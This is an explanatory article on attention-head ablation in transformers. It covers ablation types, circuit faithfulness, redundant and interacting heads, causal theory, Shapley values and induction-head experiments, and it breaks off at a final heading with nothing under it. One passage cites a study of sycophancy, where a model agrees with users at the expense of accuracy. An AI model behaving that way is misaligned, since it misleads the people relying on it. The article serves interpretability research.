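# Why ablating attention heads can find no causal component: redundant and distributed circuits in transformers

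## How a head-ablation experiment works

Attention-head ablation is a method for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher disables a small part of the model called an attention head, runs the model again on the same text, and measures how much worse it does. A large drop in performance is evidence that the behaviour depends on that head. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. It dates to 2019, when Paul Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little, as Kadem and Zheng recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

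That result could mean that most heads do little, or that they do a good deal of work that the model can also do without them. To tell which, we need to know what happens inside a model when a head is ablated.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the field's standard test case, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all.

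Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the combined output of the layer's heads, m(i) is the output of its MLP, and r(0) is the vector the token started with. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

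Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to", the right continuation is "Mary", but the vector at the final "to" starts out with no information about Mary. A head assigns weights to the tokens so far, takes a weighted average of information from their positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at "to". An MLP cannot do this because it works on one position at a time.

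Standard descriptions of the attention layer make its heads look entangled. The layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by an output matrix W. Elhage and colleagues show that the entanglement is only apparent. Cut W into one block per head, and the product becomes a plain sum:

W · [r₁, r₂, …] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Removing the second head means deleting the term W₂r₂. The other heads in that layer produce the same outputs as before, because they all work in parallel from the same input. Later components take the changed residual stream as input, so their outputs may change too.

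Because the layer's output is a sum over heads, the ablation has to come before the multiplication by W, while each head's output is still separate. Huang points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) that it is easy to write code that zeroes a slice of the layer's finished output instead. That code removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's.

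### The procedure

A standard experiment runs as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour, and collect prompts that bring it out.
2. Choose a metric, and run the intact model to get a baseline.
3. Replace the output of one head, leave the rest of the model alone, and run the same prompts again.
4. Record the change in the metric.
5. Restore the head and go on to the next one.
6. Rank the heads by the size of the change.

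With L layers and H heads per layer, the loop takes L × H runs.

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, for example, studies copying. Each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, so the correct next word is the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts, using half to pick heads and the other half to test the picks. Huang ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured the log-probability of the correct word. The whole pipeline, including controls, took 199 seconds on one Apple M5 processor with no GPU, and this speed partly explains why the method is popular.

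On the held-out test prompts, removing one of the five top-ranked heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, cutting its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for the matched control, which was other heads from the same layers. Removing the top-ranked heads therefore hurts the model's predictions, but it is less clear whether these heads do the copying, because removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to simple sums, by about two-thirds as much.

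The experiment measures log-probability rather than the share of right answers because accuracy can miss a head's contribution. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and a head can contribute substantially to those answers without its removal making any of them wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the usual metrics in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and likewise warn that a metric with a threshold, such as accuracy, can make real contributors look unimportant when many components each contribute something. Log-probability is continuous, but it levels off once the model is nearly certain. It also rises with any component that favours names in general, even if the researcher wants to measure only what favours Mary over John.

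Researchers most trust the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Apart from a normalisation step, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so whatever a head adds to the stream also adds a term to the logit difference. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this metric on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must choose the right name from two, such as "Mary" and "John". They found an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

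### A small example

Suppose the logit difference on some prompt is 3, which makes the right name about 20 times as probable as the wrong one (e³ ≈ 20). One head contributes 2 of the 3, and everything else together contributes 1.

If the head's output is set to zero and nothing else changes, the difference falls to 1, and the right name is only 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. The recorded effect is 2, the amount the head was adding. An accuracy measure that counted only which of the two names was more probable would have recorded no effect, because the right name still leads.

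But suppose a head in a later layer responds to the altered stream by adding 1.5 more than it did before. The difference is then 2.5, and the recorded effect is 0.5, although the removed head was adding 2. An ablation measures the net change after everything downstream has responded, which equals the head's own contribution only if the contributions of the other components stay the same.

### What goes in the head's place

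The example replaced the head's output with zero. Two other replacements are common, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines all three in the same terms. Let A(x) be the head's output on a prompt x.

- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces A(x) with E[A(X′)], the head's average output over a set of reference prompts X′.
- Resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(X′), the head's output on one other prompt drawn at random.

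None of the three replacements carries information about x, but they differ in what they preserve. Mean ablation, as Wang and colleagues explain, removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. If a head always outputs some name, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name. In the example above, mean ablation would have given 2 minus what the head's average output adds. On real models, the choice of replacement can change the measured effect a great deal.

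### Circuits, and two causal questions

Few researchers want a mere ranking of heads. They want a circuit: a set of components, together with the connections between them, that produces the behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Let F(H) be the average logit difference when only the components in H are intact, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. The faithfulness of a circuit C is then

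[F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

If the intact model scores 3, the fully ablated model scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 2.4, the faithfulness is 0.8. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, a value of 1 means that the circuit and the model reach the same logit difference.

Faithfulness measures whether a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour. The components are necessary if the behaviour fails without them. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, use the same formula to test both. To test sufficiency, they ablate everything except the circuit and look for a value near 1. To test necessity, they ablate only the circuit and look for a value near 0. Ablating a single head is the necessity test applied to a circuit of one head.

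Even if a handful of heads can do the whole task, the model may not rely on them. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it, because other components may compensate once the circuit is gone. The paper therefore reports a second score, called "kill", which is the loss from disabling the circuit as a fraction of the loss from disabling every candidate component.

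A test of whether a circuit is necessary has to account for the fact that removing any large set of components does some harm, relevant or not. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also remove a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit. They measure necessity as the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is removed instead of the random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

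There remains the question of whether a circuit leaves anything out. Wang and colleagues call this completeness, and they explain it with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness and still have half the story. To catch the omission, remove the same components K from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left. If the circuit is complete, then for every K inside C the gap

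|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Let K be the whole of C₁. The circuit now has nothing left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds, so the gap is large. The trouble with this test is the phrase "for every K". The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for GPT-2 small has 26 heads, which already gives some 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers sample.

Arora and colleagues use "completeness" in a narrower sense, which is that ablating the circuit itself should lower the score to that of the fully ablated model. This is the test of Wang and colleagues with K fixed at the whole circuit, so a circuit may pass it and still fail for some smaller K.

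### The puzzle

Suppose a researcher removes each head in a model separately, and no single removal does much harm. The researcher then removes a large group of heads together, and the behaviour disappears. The single removals alone would have suggested that the heads have nothing to do with the behaviour.

A group of components can be decisive even when no single member is. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the name task well when they ablated any single MLP after the first layer, but could not do it at all when they ablated all of those MLPs together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the model's weights to group strongly connected heads into communities, and found that ablating one community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text.

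The heads may be redundant, meaning that several can each do the job alone, so ablating any one has little effect as long as another remains. The work may also be distributed across many heads, each adding a part too small to notice. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes a similar case in a model that transforms sentences, where several heads contribute to each transformation and no single head is a bottleneck. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which traces a model's reliance on names as a shortcut, the ten strongest heads account for only 29% of the summed positive effect of all heads, and the top twenty for 44%.

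In self-repair, as in the worked example, later components change their output after a head is removed and make up for part of the lost effect. Cancellation doesn't require this compensation. A head may feed two later components that push the answer in opposite directions, so removing it removes both pushes and the total barely changes. Wang and colleagues found opposing pushes in GPT-2 small, where some heads work against the correct name.

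An ablation may also show no effect because the code removed the wrong thing or because the metric could not register a change. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic prompts, so ablating heads could not have lowered its accuracy.

The cause may also lie outside the heads. If the MLPs produce the behaviour, each head really is dispensable, and removing many heads destroys the behaviour only because it damages the model as a whole. This is plausible for some models. When Li and Subramani extracted circuits from two Gemma 2 models with one standard method, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components.

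## The theory: why removing one head at a time can miss a cause

Suppose a behaviour depends only on two heads, A and B. The model scores 1 if it produces the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Each head is either intact or ablated, so there are four combinations, and we can list every result an ablation experiment could give.

The results of ablation depend on how the heads combine. In an OR pair, either head is enough. For example, both might copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, where a later component needs only one copy. In an AND pair, the behaviour requires both heads, as when one finds a repeated name and the other uses that result. In an additive pair, each head supplies half of the score regardless of the other.

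| Heads in place | OR pair | AND pair | Additive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head lowers the output by 0 in the OR pair, 1 in the AND pair and 0.5 in the additive pair. Removing both heads lowers it by 1 in every pair. A researcher who tests heads one at a time will therefore find both members of the AND and additive pairs, but neither member of the OR pair. Testing on more prompts won't reveal the OR pair, because the true effect of each single removal is zero.

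### The interaction formula

Let D(A) be the damage from removing A, meaning the intact score minus the score without A, and let D(A,B) be the damage from removing both heads. The interaction is the part of the joint damage that the single damages do not account for:

I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

| | OR pair | AND pair | Additive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(A) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D(B) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
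| D(A,B) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I(A,B) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The interaction is also the change in A's effect when B is removed. In the OR pair, removing A lowers the output by 0 while B is present and by 1 after B is removed, a change of +1.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, extend the formula to a set T of any size. In terms of damages, it reads

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) D(R), summed over all subsets R of T

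For three heads this comes to

I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

The damage from removing a set of heads then equals the sum of the damages from removing each head alone, plus the interactions of all its subsets of two or more heads. A set can have a large interaction even when every smaller set inside it has none. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the behavior, removing one or two of them does no damage. The pairwise interactions are therefore all 0, and a researcher who tested every head and every pair would find no effect. Removing all three does damage of 1, which comes entirely from the interaction of the triple.

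### What the sign means

If the joint damage is greater than the sum of the single damages, the heads are substitutes: each can compensate for the loss of the other. If the joint damage is smaller than the sum, either the heads work in series, so that once one is removed, removing the other adds little damage, or the metric has hit a floor. Suppose a model chooses between two names, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. If removing either A or B alone lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% by reducing the model to guessing, removing both will also leave it at 50%. The interaction is then −50, even if the two heads are unrelated.

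For larger groups, the useful comparison is between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages, because the sign of the highest-order term alone can mislead. If a behaviour requires all three of A, B and C, removing one, two or all three of them causes damage of 1. The formula then gives I(A,B,C) = 1 − 3 + 3 = +1, although no head can substitute for another. Subtracting the sum of the single damages from the joint damage gives 1 − 3 = −2, which has the right sign.

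Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured such interactions in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on a matching prompt that repeats no name. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this to steer the model away from the repeated name. These heads work in series, and all 36 pairs they tested across the two groups had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference. Head 2 of layer 10 instead behaves as a substitute. Removing it from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.05, while removing it after the main name-copying heads are gone lowers it by 0.31, an interaction of +0.26.

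The same experiment produced an exception to the sign rule. Head 7 of layer 10 pushes the model towards the wrong name, so removing it improves the logit difference by 1.25. If head 6 of layer 8, one of the steering heads, has already been removed, the improvement is only 0.62. Removing both heads therefore does about 0.63 more damage than the sum of the single damages, and the rule would classify them as substitutes. That classification is wrong because head 7 does harm that depends on head 6, so the rule is reliable only for heads that help the model.

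### "Redundant" means two opposite things

Authors differ on whether "redundant" means that removing two heads together has a larger or a smaller effect than the sum of removing each alone, so readers have to check which meaning is used. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by removing pairs of heads from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, and they call a pair "redundant" if the joint shift is below the sum of the single shifts and "synergistic" if it is above.

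Removing heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together, for example, produced a shift of 0.004, while the shifts from removing each alone summed to 0.019. The paper describes these heads as mutually substitutable backups, but removing substitutes has little effect when done one at a time and a large effect when done together. The paper's leading "synergistic" pair, heads 3 and 9 of the same layer, fits this pattern, with a joint shift of 0.032 against a sum of 0.018.

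The opposite usage probably arises because the sign depends on whether one starts with the heads present or removed. If both heads of an OR pair start out removed, restoring A alone gains 1, restoring B alone gains 1, and restoring both still gains only 1. The joint effect of overlapping heads is therefore smaller than the sum of their separate effects when a researcher restores them, and larger when a researcher removes them. Jain and colleagues removed heads but used the terminology that fits restoring them.

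Heads 3 and 9 aren't necessarily substitutes. The shifts in this experiment are KL divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ and grow roughly with the square of a small change. If the effects of two heads add, and both push the probabilities the same way with equal strength, the joint shift will be about four times as large as either single shift, or twice their sum. If they push in opposite directions, the joint shift can fall almost to nothing. The six pairs that Jain and colleagues report have ratios of joint shift to sum between 0.16 and 1.74, so addition alone could account for all of them.

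### How a threshold hides heads that add

A threshold can make additive heads look like an OR pair. Suppose A and B each add 4 to the logit of "Mary", nothing else contributes to it, and "John" has a logit of 3. The intact model prefers "Mary" by 8 to 3. Without A, it still prefers "Mary", by 4 to 3. It prefers "John", by 3 to 0, only when both heads are removed.

| Metric | Both heads | One head removed | Both removed | Interaction |
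|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.007 | −0.313 | −3.049 | about +2.4 |

(The log-probabilities assume that "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates.)

Accuracy holds when either head is removed alone but fails when both are removed, which is the pattern of a perfect OR pair. The logit difference falls by 4 for each head and by 8 for both, so on that metric the effects add and the heads don't interact. The result for log-probability is somewhere in between. Whether two heads interact therefore depends on the metric, and a report of redundancy based on accuracy alone may only show that the logit difference was large enough for the model to lose one head and still answer correctly.

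An analysis that uses a continuous metric can still involve a threshold. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers usually measure continuous effects, then keep only the components above some cutoff. If 40 heads each add 0.1 to a logit difference of 4, removing any one of them lowers the difference by 2.5%. A 5% cutoff would discard all 40 heads, even though together they account for the whole behaviour.

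The threshold may also lie inside the model. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third, where either one is enough to bring the third close to its maximum. The two inputs form a real OR pair, even though the neurons' activations are continuous. Removing one input hardly changes the third neuron's output, so measuring the logit difference doesn't help.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers know this problem well. In 1973 David Lewis analysed causation in terms of counterfactual dependence: event e depends on event c if e would not have happened without c. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Ablation applies the same test to a network, and Mueller criticises interpretability researchers for adopting it without accounting for its known difficulties.

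Lewis knew of those difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he took dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary. Two kinds of case show why it isn't necessary.

Overdetermination is one reason the but-for test can miss a cause. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn the whole forest down, so the forest still burns if only one is removed. The but-for test therefore finds that neither match caused the fire.

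The other is preemption. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. The first assassin's shot clearly caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because the second assassin would have killed him if the first had not fired.

In a transformer, two heads that do the same work in the intact model would be a case of overdetermination. Mueller classifies backup heads and self-repair as preemption, since the backup contributes little until the main head is removed. If the backup is perfect, removals alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because both have the four-state table of an OR pair, in which the behaviour fails only when both heads are removed. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether both heads contribute in the intact model or only one does.

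Mueller holds that preemption is the easier case because an ordinary ablation will find the main head, and removing that head will then expose the backup. This is right only if the backup compensates for only part of the loss, so that removing the main head has a measurable effect. If the backup were perfect, removing the main head would have no effect, just as the dictator dies whether or not the first assassin fires.

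Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and suspects that simultaneous causes usually add, so each has its own measurable effect. Measurements by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues offer some support. Three of the GPT-2 heads that earlier work had labelled as backups have almost no interaction with the main name-copying heads, at most 0.02 in either direction. Each has about the same effect with or without the main heads, so on this measure their effects add. If that is typical, removing one head at a time misses causes less often because of perfect OR pairs than because of cutoffs, saturation and partial compensation.

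### Is a redundant head a cause?

On the simple counterfactual account, only the pair of heads is a cause, because removing either head alone does not change the behaviour. Many people find this hard to accept, since it is odd for two heads to produce an effect together when neither has any part in producing it. Lewis thought that cases like this, called symmetrical overdetermination, were a poor test for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

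Halpern and Pearl answer yes. Their definition lets us test for dependence under a contingency, in which we hold other factors at chosen values, even values they did not actually have. Suppose the second arsonist drops no match. Whether the forest burns then depends on whether the first match falls, so the first match is a cause. By the same argument, so is the second. A further condition rules out contingencies that interfere with the process under test. For attention heads, we can apply this test by removing B first and then measuring the effect of removing A. In an OR pair, that effect is 1.

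*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a stricter version, which lets us hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had. The second match did fall, so we can't test the first by supposing that the second didn't. Under this version, the two matches together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

The stricter definition works best in cases of preemption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same test doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

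Researchers can run this test on a transformer. In the earlier example, a head adds 2 to a logit difference of 3, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5 because a later head makes up the other 1.5. If researchers record the later head's output in the intact model and hold it at that value while they remove the first head, the difference falls by the full 2.

Which definition to use depends on the researcher's goal. Someone who wants to delete a single head to save computation needs only the simple test, which shows whether the model gets worse. To explain how the intact model arrived at "Mary", it makes more sense to hold the later heads at their actual outputs, which identifies the main head as a cause and leaves out a silent backup. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know about the backup, and can find it only by considering what happens when the main head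 is removed.

Mueller argues that making the search manageable does not justify missing a few causes. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, removing one component at a time will systematically miss those kinds, and the resulting account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

### The cost of testing groups

The obvious remedy is to remove heads in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size, even with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The times below assume one second per test.

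| Groups to test | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
| Triples | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| All subsets | 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43 | about 7 × 10^35 years |

Testing every pair of heads is feasible in GPT-2 small, and testing every triple is within reach. But if any one of three heads can produce a behaviour, removing two of them has no effect, so testing pairs will miss all three. If there are four such heads, testing triples will miss them too. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million triples.

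Mueller suggests avoiding most of these tests with greedy search, a compromise that removes the head with the largest effect, leaves it out, and tests the others again. This can expose a backup once the main head is out, but in a pure OR pair, removing either head alone has no effect, so the first round gives no basis for picking either. Starting with a large group and narrowing it down can also fail, because removing a whole group sometimes does less damage than removing only part of it. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the proposed name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they removed all 144 heads.

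### Shapley values and what they conceal

Instead of searching for the right group, a researcher could average a head's effect over all groups. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the formula with heads as the players, although the paper uses it to divide credit among the inputs of a classifier and not to measure ablations:

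φ(k) = (1/m!) Σ [f(P ∪ {k}) − f(P)], summed over all orderings of the m heads

Here P is the set of heads that come before head k in the ordering, and f is the score with only the given heads in place. The method starts with no heads, adds them one by one, and credits each head with the improvement in score when it is added.

The two heads in an OR pair can be added in either order. Whichever head is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orderings gives each head one half. This is better than single removal, which gives both heads zero.

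In the AND pair, the head that joins first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each head again averages one half over the two orders. In the additive pair, each head adds 0.5 in either order, so its average is also one half. Because the three different mechanisms have identical Shapley values, a researcher who saw only those values could not tell whether removing A would eliminate none, half or all of the behaviour.

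Exact Shapley values also require a score for each of the 2^144 subsets of heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an approximation that takes less computation, giving each head its own term plus half of each of its pairwise interactions. The paper applies this to the entropies of attention patterns to choose which heads to prune. If the formula uses ablation damage instead, the approximation is exact for two heads. For three heads, any one of which suffices, it gives each head 0 instead of the correct one third, because all the single damages and pairwise interactions are 0.

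Averaging can also cancel large effects. In GPT-2 small, we can treat the 26 circuit heads as one player and the other 118 heads as a second. Removing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. The Shapley value of the other heads is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18, which would suggest that they hardly matter in either situation.

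## Controlled experiments: removing heads in small transformers

In 2019, two groups found that they could remove many of a transformer's attention heads with little loss in performance. Both worked with models built for practical tasks, mainly translation. Later researchers used small models trained on artificial tasks, where they could decide what the model had to learn, retrain it with heads missing, and sometimes test every possible combination of heads.

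### Pruning translation models and BERT

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested BERT and a model that translates English into French. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence using 6 layers of 16 heads each, and a decoder, which writes the French one. With no heads removed, it scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one.

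Setting each of the encoder's 96 heads to zero in turn changed the translation score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score improved. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

Each score measures the effect of removing one head given the rest of the model, so adding the scores doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many heads. The 96 changes the paper reports add up to a gain of about 2.6 points. If the effects were additive, deleting all of the encoder's heads would improve the translations. In fact, when Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the encoder's heads, the score fell to around 30. Across the whole model, they could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped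 sharply beyond that. Choosing which heads to remove with a gradient-based estimate gave better results than using the single-removal scores.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also tested keeping only the best head in a single layer and removing that layer's other heads. For most layers, the model did about as well with one head as with sixteen, but for one encoder-decoder attention layer, its score fell by more than 13 BLEU points.

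Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned more aggressively. They gave each head in an English-to-Russian model a gate that could switch it off, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Pruning 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, pruning 44 of 48 encoder heads from a similar model lowered BLEU by 0.25.

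The remaining heads went on learning during the pruning, so these figures don't show that the 38 or 44 pruned heads were idle. As the number of heads fell, Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" between them. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to stop functions from moving there, but functions could still move within the encoder. Their result shows how few heads a model needs if it keeps training as heads are removed, whereas an ordinary ablation involves no further training.

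A head can therefore be prunable because it does nothing, because other heads already do the same work, or because other heads learn to do it during further training.

### Induction heads

The best-understood kind of attention head is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a passage and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley".

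To do this, the induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then contains the information that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position with this information and copies "Dursley" to the output. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training.

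In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. They define in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 500th token and the 50th. In small models with attention layers but no MLPs, ablating single heads indicated that almost all of this improvement came from induction heads.

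Removing one head at a time can work well, but Olsson and colleagues warn that it may understate the importance of heads that do similar things, partly because of the normalisation step before the logits. Suppose two heads each add the same vector v to the residual stream and everything else in the stream is small. The stream is about 2v with both heads and about v with one removed. Normalisation rescales the stream to a fixed length, so the result is nearly the same in both cases. The logits therefore hardly change, although the removed head supplied about half of the stream.

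### Removing one head, or keeping one

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined this kind of masking directly. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. Its only task was to match pictures of handwritten characters with labels. Each input has the form

A 0 B 1 A → ?

where A and B are two different characters, and 0 and 1 are labels. The right answer here is 0, the label that followed A the first time. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character. It has to look back, which is the job of an induction head.

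At first the model learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Then its loss fell abruptly and its accuracy rose to 99.99%. Induction heads formed in the second layer at the same point. Singh and colleagues measured each head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and head 3 was the strongest.

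Singh and colleagues ran two tests on the trained model to see whether it used all eight second-layer heads. The standard removal test switches off one head and leaves the other seven on. The keep-one test switches off seven and leaves one on.

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | almost unchanged |
| All except head 3 | about 98% |
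| Head 3 only | about 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |

(Guessing between the two labels gives 50%.)

The removal test suggests that head 3 matters slightly and the other seven don't matter at all. But in the keep-one test, several of those seven do much better than guessing, and the heads with the greatest induction strength get the highest accuracy. The same relationship holds across five models trained from different random starting points.

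The two tests measure a head's contribution in different company. With F as the score for a given set of heads, and N as the full set, they compare

- removal: F(N) − F(N without h)
- keep-one: F(h alone) − F(no heads)

The removal test and the keep-one test each measure one of the terms that a Shapley value averages for a head h. In the removal test, h is added last, when the other seven heads have already brought accuracy close to 100%, so it can add little. In the keep-one test, h is added first, when there is most to gain. For an OR pair, where either head is enough on its own, the removal test gives each head a score of 0 and the keep-one test gives each a score of 1.

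However, the keep-one test gives 0 for both heads of an AND pair, so a researcher who ran only this test would miss heads that work in series. Singh and colleagues left the first layer switched on. Without its previous-token heads, the induction heads would have had nothing to match.

The first layer also contained redundancy. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads there, heads 1, 2 and 5. When they removed these singly, only head 2 seemed to matter much. When they instead kept just one head in each layer, they found several working routes. Head 1 could supply head 3 of the second layer, head 2 could supply heads 1, 2 and 3, and head 5 could supply heads 1 and 3. The best route, from head 2 to head 3, reached 90% accuracy with every other head's part in the matching removed. (The experiment held fixed the information that second-layer heads copy, so it tested only whether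 they could find the right label.)

### Are these heads redundant or additive?

Singh and colleagues use both words. They call the heads additive because the model's loss falls each time they switch on another one, starting with the strongest. The same happens with head 3 left off throughout. This shows that every extra head helps, but not that the heads' effects sum, which is what "additive" means for the pairs in the previous section.

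Judged by accuracy, head 3 and the other seven heads as a group look like an OR pair. Removing head 3 lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and so does removing the other seven. If the model can only guess once all eight are off, removing them all lowers accuracy by about 50 points, far more than the sum of the two separate drops.

But heads whose contributions to the logits simply add together can produce the same accuracies, and Singh and colleagues did not report the logit difference. Their results show that removing one head at a time hid real contributions, though they leave open whether the heads interact inside the model or only in their effect on accuracy.

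### Training with one head

A model may form eight induction heads, even though one can nearly do the job, because it needs the others while it is learning. Singh and colleagues tested this by retraining the model eight times from the same starting point, each time keeping a different one of the eight second-layer heads and switching off the other seven throughout training.

All eight of these models learned the task almost perfectly, even those built on heads that had been weak in the original model. A head's weakness there therefore doesn't mean it can't learn the task. But the eight models learned more slowly than the full model. Training with head 3 and one other head brought the learning curve close to the full model's. Singh and colleagues conclude that spare heads help networks learn faster, even when the final solution doesn't need them.

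Redundancy is sometimes attributed to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backup components. But Singh and colleagues found redundancy in models trained without dropout.

Singh and colleagues also considered whether the later heads form to correct head 3's mistakes, but left the question open. On its own, head 3 gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If the other heads specialised in those sequences, they should do unusually well on them, but they mostly do worse than usual, which suggests that the sequences are just hard. On the other hand, head 3 is relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 copy those two almost without error.

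### Four heads that retrieve a code word

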